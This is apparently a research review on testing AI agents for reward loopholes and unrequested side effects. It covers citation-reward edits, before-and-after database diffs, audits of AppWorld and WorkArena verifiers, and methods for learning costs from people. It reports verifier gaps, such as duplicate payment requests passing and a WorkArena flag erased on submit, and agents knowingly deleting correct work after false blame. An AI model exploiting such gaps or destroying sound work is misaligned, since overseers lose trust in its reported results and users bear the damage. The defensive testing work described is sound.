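To check for loopholes, Knox and colleagues suggest editing a run just enough to remove its bad behavior, then comparing the two scores. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) automate a version of the reverse test by adding a fault to a saved run. They study language-model agents that search for passages and then answer a question with citations. One edit replaces a citation with one to a real passage that the agent never retrieved, leaving the answer and searches unchanged. The reward fails the test if the edited run scores at least as high as the original.

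A reward based only on the answer failed every time because the edit left its score unchanged. A reward that also scored evidence and penalized several kinds of cheating still failed on 6.66% of 593 questions when the program chose the most successful of up to eight edits. Strengthening the penalty for citing a passage the agent had not retrieved reduced the failures to zero, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence.

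Adding more penalties made the reward weaker again. A stricter version with several further terms failed on 3.37% of the questions. In one case, the edit gained 0.81 points under the original reward, and the strengthened penalty of 1.2 made that a loss of 0.39. But the stricter version also penalized the original run by 0.8 for citing a passage that the benchmark's annotators had not marked as evidence. The edit replaced that citation and removed the penalty, so the edited run scored 0.41 points higher than the original. Designers who add a term should repeat the earlier checks, even if the new term looks harmless.

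Neither people nor programs can check for a harm nobody has thought of. The program tests only the edits its designers wrote, and the elevator analysis covers a fire alarm only because someone thought of fire. In the citation test, the repaired reward can confirm that the agent retrieved a passage, but not that the passage supports the answer. Reviewers can think of more harms if they consult a wheelchair user, a maintenance worker or a neighbor, but this can't make the list complete.

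Checking a reward on paper can also reveal a fault that a trained system has never exploited. Liu and colleagues trained one agent with the original reward and another with the repaired one. The strengthened penalty applied in only 18 of the second agent's 58,368 training runs. In later tests, the agent trained with the original reward never cited an unretrieved passage in 3,840 runs, so the repair had no such behavior to reduce. Longer training might have led that agent to the loophole, but only testing the agent could show that.

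## Testing for changes nobody asked for

A tester can look for side effects missing from a planner's cost model by recording the state of the world before and after a run, then subtracting the requested changes. Whatever remains is a side effect. The tester still has to judge which side effects matter but, unlike someone reviewing the model on paper, doesn't have to predict them.

### Comparing the state before and after

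Suppose a clerk at a delivery firm tells a software agent to move Ms. Lee's parcel from Wednesday to Friday and to email her once to confirm. Comparing the firm's database before and after gives this list:

| Record | Before | After | Requested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's delivery day | Wednesday | Friday | Yes |
| Emails to Lee | 0 | 2 | Only one |
| Lee's note to the driver | "Leave with neighbor" | Blank | No |
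| Khan's delivery day | Friday | Monday | No |
| Time of last edit | 9:02 | 9:15 | No, but harmless |

The agent did what the clerk asked. It also sent a second email, lost Lee's instructions, and moved another customer, Khan, to make room in Friday's van. That may have been the only way to fit Lee's parcel in, but the clerk would probably have wanted to know. A test that checked only Lee's delivery day and whether she was sent an email would have passed.

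*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a general procedure for stored records. Each record has a unique key, so a program can sort the differences into added, deleted and modified records. The program ignores fields that the tester has listed in advance as changing meaninglessly on every run, such as the time of the last edit.

The comparison can show only what the snapshots contain. The firm's database has no entry for a parcel that blocks a corridor, so finding that harm takes a camera or a person on site. Two snapshots also miss a change that the agent makes and then reverses, like the front door left open during the shopping trip. On a live system, other people may have caused some of the differences. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every run its own copy of the database, starting from the same state.

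### Why unchecked effects are free

When a verifier checks only the requested result, side effects don't change the reward. A small difference elsewhere in the reward can then determine whether training favors an action that causes them. Suppose an agent sends a payment request and the connection drops, so it can't tell whether the request arrived. It can check the list of requests and resend only if this one is missing, or it can resend immediately. If half of such requests arrived the first time, checking first takes 1.5 calls on average and resending immediately takes 1. A training reward that deducts 0.01 per call therefore favors resending immediately by 0.005, even though half of the resent requests ask somebody to pay twice.

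### An audit of two verifiers

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests whether the two benchmarks' verifiers miss side effects. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as payments and music, which agents operate through code. WorkArena gives agents office tasks on ServiceNow, a workplace platform they use through a web browser. Researchers also train agents on both benchmarks, using the verifiers' verdicts as rewards.

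The audit adapts mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Abrich edited each benchmark's own correct solution by hand so that it left out some of the work, entered a wrong value, or added a change that the task didn't request. The edited solution ran through the benchmark's normal actions, and a separate program inspected the stored data before the verifier graded it. Abrich counted a pass as false only if this inspection confirmed the planted error, because some edits are harmless. For example, liking a song twice may leave it liked once.

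One AppWorld task is to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests, but Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received a second request and notification for the same meal. The run still passed the tests. They checked that nobody had edited or deleted an existing request, and used the receiver to match each new request to an expected share. Because the duplicate had the same receiver as the original, the two were merged into one entry, and no test counted the requests.

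Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks, which consisted of three variants of each of 16 templates.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The tests rejected the run | 9 |
| The tests passed it, and the repeat added no counted write | 33 |
| The tests passed it, and the independent check confirmed an extra write | 6 |

The six confirmed false passes were the three variants of the dinner task and the three variants of a task that adds songs to a queue. The other 33 passes are unconfirmed because the check counted writes to each table but didn't compare their contents. Only 15 of the 48 repeats added a write and so could have done harm, and the tests missed 6 of those 15.

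The repair added one test for each template. The dinner test required exactly one new request per coworker who still owed money, and the song test required the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. Abrich also tried them on 13 older agent runs that the original tests had passed, and they rejected none. In one of those runs, the agent had also started playing music, which nobody had asked for. Both versions of the tests allowed this because the repair only counts queued songs.

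WorkArena has a safeguard against extra changes. A script in the web page sets a flag if the agent alters a form field that the task doesn't mention, and the verifier fails the run if it finds the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. Abrich paired each correct run with one that filled in a single unrequested field, and called the verifier once per run, after submission. The verifier passed both runs in all 36 valid pairs. The other 48 of the 84 scheduled pairs were excluded because either a configuration check failed or the program couldn't fill the chosen field.

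Calling the verifier after every field closed only part of the gap, as a second experiment with the same 12 fields showed.

| Unrequested field | Runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Filled first, any type | 12 | Rejected |
| Drop-down menu, filled last | 4 | Rejected |
| Text or reference field, filled last | 8 | Passed |

Abrich attributes this to timing. A drop-down menu registers a change as soon as the user picks an option, but a text field registers one only when the user moves on. If the text field comes last, the user moves on by clicking "submit", and the new page clears the flag before the verifier can read it. A repaired copy that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

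Neither verifier was confirmed to have wrongly passed a run with missing or incorrect work. AppWorld's verifier rejected all 168 such runs, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. In the other nine, the omitted field already held the right value by default. Abrich cautions that this contrast partly reflects which cases the audit covered, since a person wrote every edit after reading the verifiers' code.

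For the same reason, the counts don't show how common such loopholes are. Six in 48 can't be treated as a rate of 12.5%, because Abrich didn't draw the edits or tasks at random and variants of a template nearly always got the same verdict. In AppWorld, Abrich tested only one kind of unrequested change, a repeat of the last call. He also didn't train an agent, so the audit doesn't show that an agent would find either loophole during training. But three published training methods use the dinner tasks, and their formulas would give full reward for a duplicate request.

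Agents sometimes repeat payment requests without being asked to. In older AppWorld runs that Abrich examined, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request made the same call twice, and 6 of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, so none gained from the repeat, and none came from the two tasks with the loophole.

The test program can also be at fault. An earlier version of the audit counted nine more form runs as false passes, but Abrich withdrew them after finding that the program had overwritten the serial number the verifier expected. Abrich heads a company that develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions, but has published the code and evidence so that others can recompute the counts.

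Abrich also cites a 2026 study that supports this with a different method. Sun altered the final states of valid runs in three benchmarks and reran the official graders. The graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and all ten that they missed were changes outside the task. A language model that reads the runs may not be a good substitute. In AgentHorizon, another benchmark that Abrich cites, the judge that did best on side effects correctly identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of the 232 runs that contained one.

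### Grading the whole difference

Each of Abrich's repairs closes one gap. *Agent-Diff* instead fails a run for any change that the task doesn't account for. Pysklo and colleagues built copies of four workplace services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and wrote 224 tasks for them with the help of language models. Each task has a list of assertions specifying which records the agent should add, delete or modify, with what contents and how many of each. A program compares the database before and after the run and requires an assertion for every difference, except in fields on an ignore list. Because each assertion includes a count, a run that created a duplicate payment request would fail even if nobody had anticipated duplicates.

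Any unexplained change reduces a task's score to zero. If a task has four assertions, an agent that satisfies three and changes nothing else scores 3 out of 4. An agent that satisfies all four but also deletes an unrelated file scores 0, and so does one that satisfies all four but also creates a sensible folder the task's author didn't foresee. The rule detects unrequested changes but penalizes them all equally, and it can fail good work when a task has several acceptable results.

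Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models, which passed between 29% and 76% of tasks when they had no documentation for the services. These pass rates don't measure how often side effects occur, because a run can also fail by not doing the task. The copied services also leave out effects such as notifications, which the paper treats as irrelevant to grading. Those effects might still matter to the people they reach, such as the coworker who got two notifications about one dinner.

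An agent that does nothing would pass a check for extra changes, so a separate check is still needed for whether it completed the task. Abrich mentions an earlier audit which found that another benchmark, τ-bench, scored empty responses as successful on some tasks.

### Damage to work that was already correct

The number of changed records is a poor measure of harm. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, measure harm by running the events that depend on the agent's work and recording the fraction that fail. In one task, that work is a certificate setting that a website needs for secure connections. After the run, a program attempts 60 connections, which all succeed if the setting is intact. If the agent has removed it, they all fail, even though a file comparison would show only one small edit.

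The benchmark has 365 tasks in six domains. In each task, an agent does its work correctly and is then falsely blamed for a problem. For example, a team leader might say that the certificate setting caused a mismatch and ask the agent to resolve it. The files contain good reasons for keeping the work as it is, but the facts that would settle the dispute are on a system the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

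Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in the coding tool Claude Code. The agents damaged the correct work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest rate, and 60.06% with MiniMax-M2.7, the highest. Many agents did so knowingly. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate and that deleting the setting would cut off secure access, then deleted it anyway. MiniMax-M2.7 damaged the work in 19% of the runs where it had cited the evidence for keeping it.

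How often agents damaged work also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode. Averaged over two models and four harnesses, the rate fell from 41.9% to 11.9% when destructive commands were blocked until the agent cited new evidence or a user confirmed them.

Since every accusation in the benchmark is false, an agent that refused all later corrections would get a perfect score. The results therefore don't show whether the block would also hinder a justified repair. They also don't show how often real agents face false accusations, because Mao and colleagues wrote the benchmark's accusations for these tasks.

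### Upkeep of code

Even a complete comparison of the states before and after an agent's work can miss future maintenance problems. An agent that adds a feature to a program may change only the lines the request calls for and pass every test, yet leave the program harder to change later. To measure this, a tester has to set further tasks that build on the agent's own work.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to organize it. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to two more languages, and by the fifth stage has to support three others. An agent that writes Python-specific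 rules throughout the program at the start must rewrite them later, while one that keeps each language's rules separate only has to add more.

One of the two measures of quality, structural erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function f has a mass

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where SLOC is its number of lines and CC is its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through it. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has two functions of complexity 5 and one of complexity 12, each with 25 lines. Their masses are 25, 25 and 60, so erosion is 60/110, or 0.55. If the agent adds the next feature to the largest function, raising it to complexity 20 and 49 lines, its mass becomes 140 and erosion rises to 140/190, or 0.74. If it writes a separate function of complexity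 9 and 25 lines instead, erosion falls to 60/155, or 0.39. Both versions could pass the same tests.

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and compared the results with 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
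| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |

No model solved any problem from start to finish, and the best model passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last. Instructions to avoid wasteful code made the programs cleaner at the start, but in most cases the programs still deteriorated at about the same pace. For GPT-5.5, the instructions reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 but also reduced the share of stages passed from 14.8% to 9.2%.

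The comparison with human projects is rough because each stage adds a whole feature, while a single human change may be a few lines. Erosion is also an indirect measure of how hard the code is to maintain, and the cost could be rising partly because later stages are larger or harder. A cleaner test would set the same later task on two versions of the program, one written by people and one by the agent.

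*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) uses that design. In one case, the human developers had fixed a fault by defining an alias, a second name that code anywhere in the file could use. The agent fixed only the symptoms that the tests covered, and its change passed those tests and the tests for the next task. Later code from the project's real history relied on the alias. When the agent had to make another small change, it succeeded on the developers' version, but on its own version 8 of 10 tests failed because the names were undefined. The failing code was unrelated to the new task, so testing the original change more thoroughly at the time might not have exposed the problem.

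### Maintainers and reviewers

People who maintain a program can sometimes foresee such costs. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents as if deciding whether to accept them. The patches were solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades agents with automated tests, and all but 31 had passed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which patches came from AI. They would have accepted only 68% of the human patches again.

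METR used that 68% to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the scores from automated grading. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Upkeep explains only part of this gap. Some patches broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and better tests might have caught those failures. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which matters mainly to whoever edits the code next. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and didn't get the chance that human contributors normally have to revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

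The time people spend reviewing an agent's work is also a downstream effect. If an agent saves a programmer 30 minutes but two reviewers each need 20 more minutes to check the work, the team loses 10 minutes even though the programmer's own figures improve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting approval, grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each roughly doubled.

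The company kept up mainly by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. The share with at least one human reviewer fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it later had 310, so the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. Approvals without any comment also roughly doubled.

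This didn't lead to a matching rise in visible failures. Pull requests that undo an earlier change rose 1.4 times per developer, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. That is some evidence against a collapse in quality, but this measure includes only mistakes that someone noticed and reversed. The alias fault, for instance, would have stayed hidden until later code needed the missing name. The study covers one company under an unusual mandate, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a similar burden among 24 developers with heavy review loads. They blamed the number, size and quality of AI-assisted pull requests, as well as authors who took too little responsibility for them. Because the researchers chose people who already reviewed a lot, the interviews help explain the burden but are weaker evidence of how widespread it is.

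### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a tester compares the state before and after 300 runs and finds no harm. The true rate of harm could still be above zero. If each run independently does harm with probability p, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore produce such a clean result less than one time in twenty, which is what it means to say that the rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit is

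p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether an accident rate of 1% is low enough depends on the size of the harm. Suppose an agent saves $2 a run compared with a clerk, and each accident costs $500. A 1% rate would add $5 a run, so after 300 clean runs, the clerk could still be cheaper. To rule that out, the tester would need the upper limit on the accident rate to fall below $2/$500, or 0.4%, which takes about 750 clean runs.

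The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are 30 repeats of each of ten tasks, and the agent does the same thing every time it sees a task, the tester has examined only ten cases. The upper limit on the share of tasks that lead to harm is then about 26%. This matters in Abrich's results, where every variant got the same verdict in 107 of the 109 groups in which several variants of a template had the same edit.

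The limit also applies only to harm that the comparison can detect. If the comparison catches half of all harmful changes, 300 clean runs put the true rate below about 2% instead of 1%. The limit also holds only for the test conditions. The difference between Claude Code and OpenCode for Grok 4.5 shows that changing the harness can alter the rate, even with the same model and tasks. Customer requests that the test tasks didn't include can alter it too.

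### Testing again after every correction

Correcting the cost model changes which action the planner prefers, so earlier test results may no longer apply. An example is the delivery van from before, with a back-street route added to its options.

| Route | Estimated cost | Omitted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| Back streets | $11 | $7 | $18 |
| Ring road | $12 | $1 | $13 |

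The van takes the town route, and a test reveals the missing $5. The designer adds it, which raises the estimate for that route to $15. The planner now picks the back streets, which actually cost $18, so the correction makes the outcome $3 worse. The first test couldn't have revealed this, because the van never drove down the back streets. The planner chooses the ring road only after a second test reveals the missing $7.

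The same can happen when a designer corrects a verifier. Liu and colleagues' stricter citation reward brought back a fault that a simpler version had removed. A repaired verifier can also start to reject good work, so Abrich regraded the correct runs along with the duplicates.

Rerunning old tests catches corrections that break something else. In *SlopCodeBench*, GPT-5.5 passed the new tests in 28.1% of stages, but passed both the new tests and all the earlier ones in only 14.8%. In nearly half the stages where the program passed the new tests, it failed at least one earlier test.

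Rerunning old tests can't re-establish the statistical limit, however. Suppose 300 runs reveal three harmful changes and the designer fixes all three. Repeating the same 300 tasks may well reveal none, but the designer has now fitted the planner to those tasks. To claim again that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs 300 runs without a harmful change on tasks that weren't used to make the fixes.

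## Learning the missing costs from people

Comparing records before and after a run shows that an agent moved Khan's delivery to Monday, but only Khan can say how much he minds. A planner can find out what people mind by asking them before it acts or by learning from their reactions. It can also infer their wishes from the goal they wrote down or from how they keep their surroundings. Methods that take less of people's time require more assumptions about those people.

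### Asking before acting

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a planner that changes only what it has permission to change. The planner sorts features of the world, such as whether a door is open, into free features that it may change, locked features that it must not change, and unknown features. It treats unknown features as locked until a person says otherwise, and asks about those it could change to get a better plan.

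In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require opening an inner door, and some also require moving a box that might hold something fragile. Suppose the routes take these times:

| Route | Changes that need permission | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 seconds |
| Past the first box | First box, inner door | 14 seconds |
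| Past the second box | Second box, inner door | 15 seconds |
| Around both boxes | Inner door | 20 seconds |
| The long way | None | 30 seconds |

The planner first finds which features are worth asking about. When every unknown feature is free to change, the best route crosses the carpet. The planner then locks the carpet and replans. The new best route goes past the first box, and the planner adds that box and the inner door to its list. It keeps locking combinations of the listed features until no new feature appears. A third box and an outside door are never on a best route, so the robot doesn't ask about them. The four listed features have 16 combinations, and earlier results let the planner skip 11 of them.

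It then has to choose a question, because the person may be willing to answer only one or two. Let F be the set of features that the person would free if asked about all of them, and T(q, F) the time of the best permitted route after the robot asks question q. The planner picks the q with the lowest maximum regret, where

maximum regret of q = max over q′ and F of [T(q, F) − T(q′, F)].

Regret is the time lost by not having asked a better question. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free. The robot then takes 30 seconds, but asking about the door would have cut that to 20, so the regret is 10. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet is free. It again takes 30 seconds, but asking about the carpet would have cut that to 10, so the regret is 20. Asking about a box also has a maximum regret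 of 20, since no route needs only a box. The robot asks about the carpet because that question has the lowest maximum regret. If it can ask about two features, it picks the carpet and the door, with a maximum regret of 6.

Judging each question by its worst outcome wouldn't work here, because whatever the robot asks, the worst outcome is that the person refuses and the robot is left with the 30-second route. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports a similar advantage for regret in earlier work on learning rewards through questions. Policies chosen by minimax regret came much closer to the best possible result than policies chosen for their worst case, but took longer to compute.

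Zhang and colleagues tested the planner in a small grid with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. Its lead over a greedy method was largest when ten features were relevant and the robot could ask about four. But each relevant feature can double the number of combinations. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) ran the method on grid worlds where every feature was unknown, and it didn't solve any problems within 30 minutes.

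The 2018 planner starts with a safe route and tries to improve on it. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with a robot that has no safe route yet. The robot estimates how likely the person is to let it change each feature, and tries to ask as few questions as possible before it either finds a permitted plan or proves that none exists.

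A robot might have two routes to a resident's flat that both require propping open a fire door. One also crosses a flower bed, and the other requires moving a bench. With the paper's numbers, the chance of permission is 0.5 for the door and 0.6 for each of the others. If the robot asks about the flower bed first because the person is likely to agree, it asks 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first is better because a refusal rules out both routes. If the person agrees, the robot asks about the flower bed, and asks about the bench only if the person refuses permission to cross the flower bed. The average is then 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions.

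This works only if the robot has a variable for the thing it might damage. A robot with no variable for the carpet would classify the fastest route as changing nothing and take it without asking. The person also has to understand what the variables represent. Even then, a yes-or-no answer can be too coarse. For example, the door's owner may not mind the robot opening it as long as the robot closes it again.

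The person who permits a robot to dirty the carpet may not be the one who has to clean it. Both papers assume a single user, and Zhang and colleagues leave robots that answer to several people for future work. Such a robot could require everyone's consent, but if five residents would each agree 90% of the time, independently, all five would agree only 59% of the time. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue that a planner needs to count its effects on other people explicitly, because preserving its own ability to do later tasks doesn't necessarily preserve theirs.

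### Learning from reactions

A robot can also act first and learn from how people respond. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) introduced a method for a robot that starts with no knowledge of its side effects. Feedback assigns a penalty to some combinations of state and action, and a program trained on these examples predicts the penalty for the rest. The robot then replans using the predicted penalties, within the slack that its users allow.

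In their 2022 journal paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated tasks, pushing a box through a room with rugs and driving past puddles. The penalty was 10 for a severe side effect, such as splashing a pedestrian, and 5 for a mild one.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the robot can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Gives a figure for randomly chosen actions | People may give wrong figures |
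| Strict approval | Rejects any harmful action among randomly chosen ones | Treats mild harm as severe |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severely harmful actions | Treats mild harm as harmless |
| Corrections | Watches the robot and replaces each bad action | Treats every other action in that state as harmful |
| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task | Treats every difference from its own plan as harmful, and learns nothing about states the person didn't visit |

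Corrections required the fewest examples to teach the robot to avoid harm, but someone had to watch it constantly. Exact penalties and strict approval also reduced the harm considerably within 500 queries. Lenient approval did less well because it gave no information about mild effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more didn't always remove the remaining harm. The robot could also learn without a person by trying actions in a simulator, although a designer still had to supply the penalties.

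These differences follow from how the robot interprets each signal. Suppose a car approaching a puddle can continue fast, slow down, turn left or turn right, and only continuing fast does harm. If a person interrupts and tells it to slow down, the car marks the other three actions as harmful, even though turning left or right is fine.

Strict approval causes a different error when some harm is unavoidable. Suppose one route pushes the box over three squares of a delicate rug and another over four squares of a tougher one. The true penalties are 3 × 10 = 30 and 4 × 5 = 20. Strict approval assigns 10 to every rejected action, so the robot compares 30 with 40 and chooses the delicate rug. Strict approval also performed worse in the experiments when the robot couldn't avoid every side effect.

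None of the signals works well if the robot can't represent what triggers the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor surface from the box-pushing robot's state, and puddles and pedestrians from the car's. People then gave conflicting feedback about situations the robot couldn't tell apart. If three pushes in ten cross a rug and each of those three carries a penalty of 10, a robot that can't distinguish rugs from bare floor learns an average penalty of 3 for every push. This discourages pushing in general, and can lead the robot to choose a short route across a rug instead of a longer one on bare floor.

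Late feedback causes a similar problem because the method assumes that harm appears immediately after the action that caused it. If the owner finds a $20 stain in the evening, after 40 pushes, the robot can't tell which push made it. Spreading the cost evenly would charge $0.50 to each push, including the 39 that did no damage. The method also can't represent harm that depends on a whole sequence of actions and can't be split into a penalty for each action.

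Feedback from someone the side effect doesn't reach can be worse than no feedback. A passenger who stays dry may approve of driving fast through a puddle, even if the splash soaks a pedestrian, and the car then records a penalty of zero. More approvals from passengers would increase the car's confidence in the wrong penalty.

The more recent *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a method meant to make better use of people's time. The robot chooses both which states to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. It groups similar states and asks more questions in groups where the latest feedback contradicted its predictions. It chooses the kind of feedback by considering how much it has learned from each kind, how likely the person is to respond, and how much effort a response takes. For example, it might ask for detailed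 corrections in a few important states and simple approval elsewhere.

Their seven kinds of feedback include tracking the person's gaze and asking which of two actions is safer. If both actions are safe, the person picks one at random and the robot wrongly marks the other as unacceptable, even though the person answered honestly. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is immediate and accurate, so choosing the format well doesn't solve the problem of the evening complaint. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also combines signals, training reward models on six types of simulated feedback, and notes that researchers have rarely compared them empirically.

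### Noticing that a feature is missing

When the robot lacks a relevant feature, the corrections themselves may reveal it. Many programs that learn from people assume that a person chooses a trajectory τ with probability

p(τ | θ) ∝ exp(θᵀΦ(τ)),

where Φ(τ) is the list of the trajectory's measured features and θ is the list of their weights. The person usually picks a trajectory with a high reward, but sometimes makes mistakes. If no choice of θ makes the observed corrections likely, something may be missing from Φ.

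A robot arm might measure only the length of its path. Suppose its owner pushes it onto a longer path ten times near a laptop, and ten times elsewhere on the table she pulls it back from an equally long detour to the direct path. Because the detours are the same length, a model of her corrections has to give the longer path the same probability every time. The best fit is 0.5, which makes the chance of this exact pattern 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If the arm also measured distance from the laptop, suitable weights could make each correction 99% likely and the whole pattern 82% likely.

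Andreea Bobu and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to robot arms that people correct by hand. Their robot estimates how well its known features explain a correction, and learns less from corrections they explain badly. This keeps it from wrongly concluding, for example, that the owner likes long paths. But random pushes would also fit badly, so a poor fit alone doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Unlike random pushes, the owner's corrections are consistent at each place. A robot that can't detect laptops might therefore learn to avoid the laptop's location, which would work until somebody moved the laptop.

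A blind spot is a related fault, in which two situations need different actions but look the same to the system. Ramya Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) studied blind spots in systems trained in simulators. A car whose simulator had no ambulances may treat an ambulance behind it as an ordinary van. If a person would have pulled over in 8 of 100 such encounters, a majority vote would label the situation safe. Yet if people gave the wrong label only 1% of the time, their mistakes alone would produce eight or more objections less than once in 100,000 sets of 100 encounters.

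Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as noisy evidence and estimate how likely each situation is to contain a blind spot. The system can then hand control to a person in situations that look risky. This helps even before anyone has named the missing feature, but a person has to take over each time, including for the 92 ordinary vans.

A feature can also be available to the robot but nearly absent from its training examples. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for such features by comparing demonstrations. If people care about a feature and demonstrate it well, its value should vary little from one demonstration to the next. If the value varies widely, the robot explains in ordinary language what it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address it. Robots recovered the intended reward better with these requests than with random requests or passive data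 collection. Wide variation might also mean that nobody cares about the feature, and the extra demonstrations can help show whether anyone does. The method can't detect a feature that the robot doesn't measure at all.

Language models can propose the missing feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that revises a robot's features after a spoken correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the existing features account for the correction. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to calculate it. It then checks whether the person meant something broader, and may also extend the feature to all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features it assesses as irrelevant. FLEX uses the spoken correction only to decide which features to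 include, so the robot learns from demonstrations how much each one matters.

Adding features isn't enough by itself. An earlier method that only added features scored 1.00, on a scale from 0 for the worst route to 1 for the best, in a navigation test where the robot needed a new feature. It scored 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow, such as one that covered a single hot appliance when the person meant all of them. Across simulated tasks and a study with a real robot, FLEX earned higher rewards than the methods that used only one kind of edit. The experiments used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so current models might propose better features.

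The new code can still use only what the robot perceives. FLEX assumes that each object comes with a description in words, and a feature called "wet floor" doesn't help a robot whose camera can't see a thin layer of spilled water. Removing features can also turn a known cost into an omitted one. A person who complains about a laptop hasn't given the robot permission to knock over the bowl next to it, and deleting the bowl's feature omits a real cost if someone else in the house cares about the bowl. Because each correction follows a mistake, the robot has to change the world slowly enough for people to respond, as in the theorem on updating a proxy.

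### Treating the written cost as evidence

A designer who writes a cost function usually has particular settings in mind. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the function as evidence of what the designer wants in those settings, but as little or no evidence about anything the settings didn't contain.

Let w be the true costs and w̃ the written ones. Let c(w̃, w) be the true cost of what the planner does in the designer's setting when it follows w̃. The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that work well in that setting:

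P(w̃ | w) = exp(−βc(w̃, w)) / Σᵥ exp(−βc(v, w)).

The sum covers every function v that the designer could have written, and β measures how reliably the designer picks a good one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true costs:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) P(w).

Suppose a designer tests a van in a town with a 10-minute route through a puddle and a 12-minute dry route. The planner initially assigns equal probability to splashing people being harmless and to it being as bad as a 5-minute delay. The designer could write a function that ignores splashing, which sends the van through the puddle, or one that adds a 5-minute penalty for it, which sends the van around. With β = 1, the probability that the designer writes the first function is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, if splashing is harmless, and 1/(1 + e³), or 0.05, if it is as bad as a 5-minute delay. A planner that receives the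 first function therefore assigns a 95% probability to splashing being harmless.

If the test town had no puddles, both functions would have produced the same route, so the designer would have been equally likely to write either. The planner would still consider the two possibilities equally likely, because the missing splash penalty would give it no evidence about whether the designer minds splashing.

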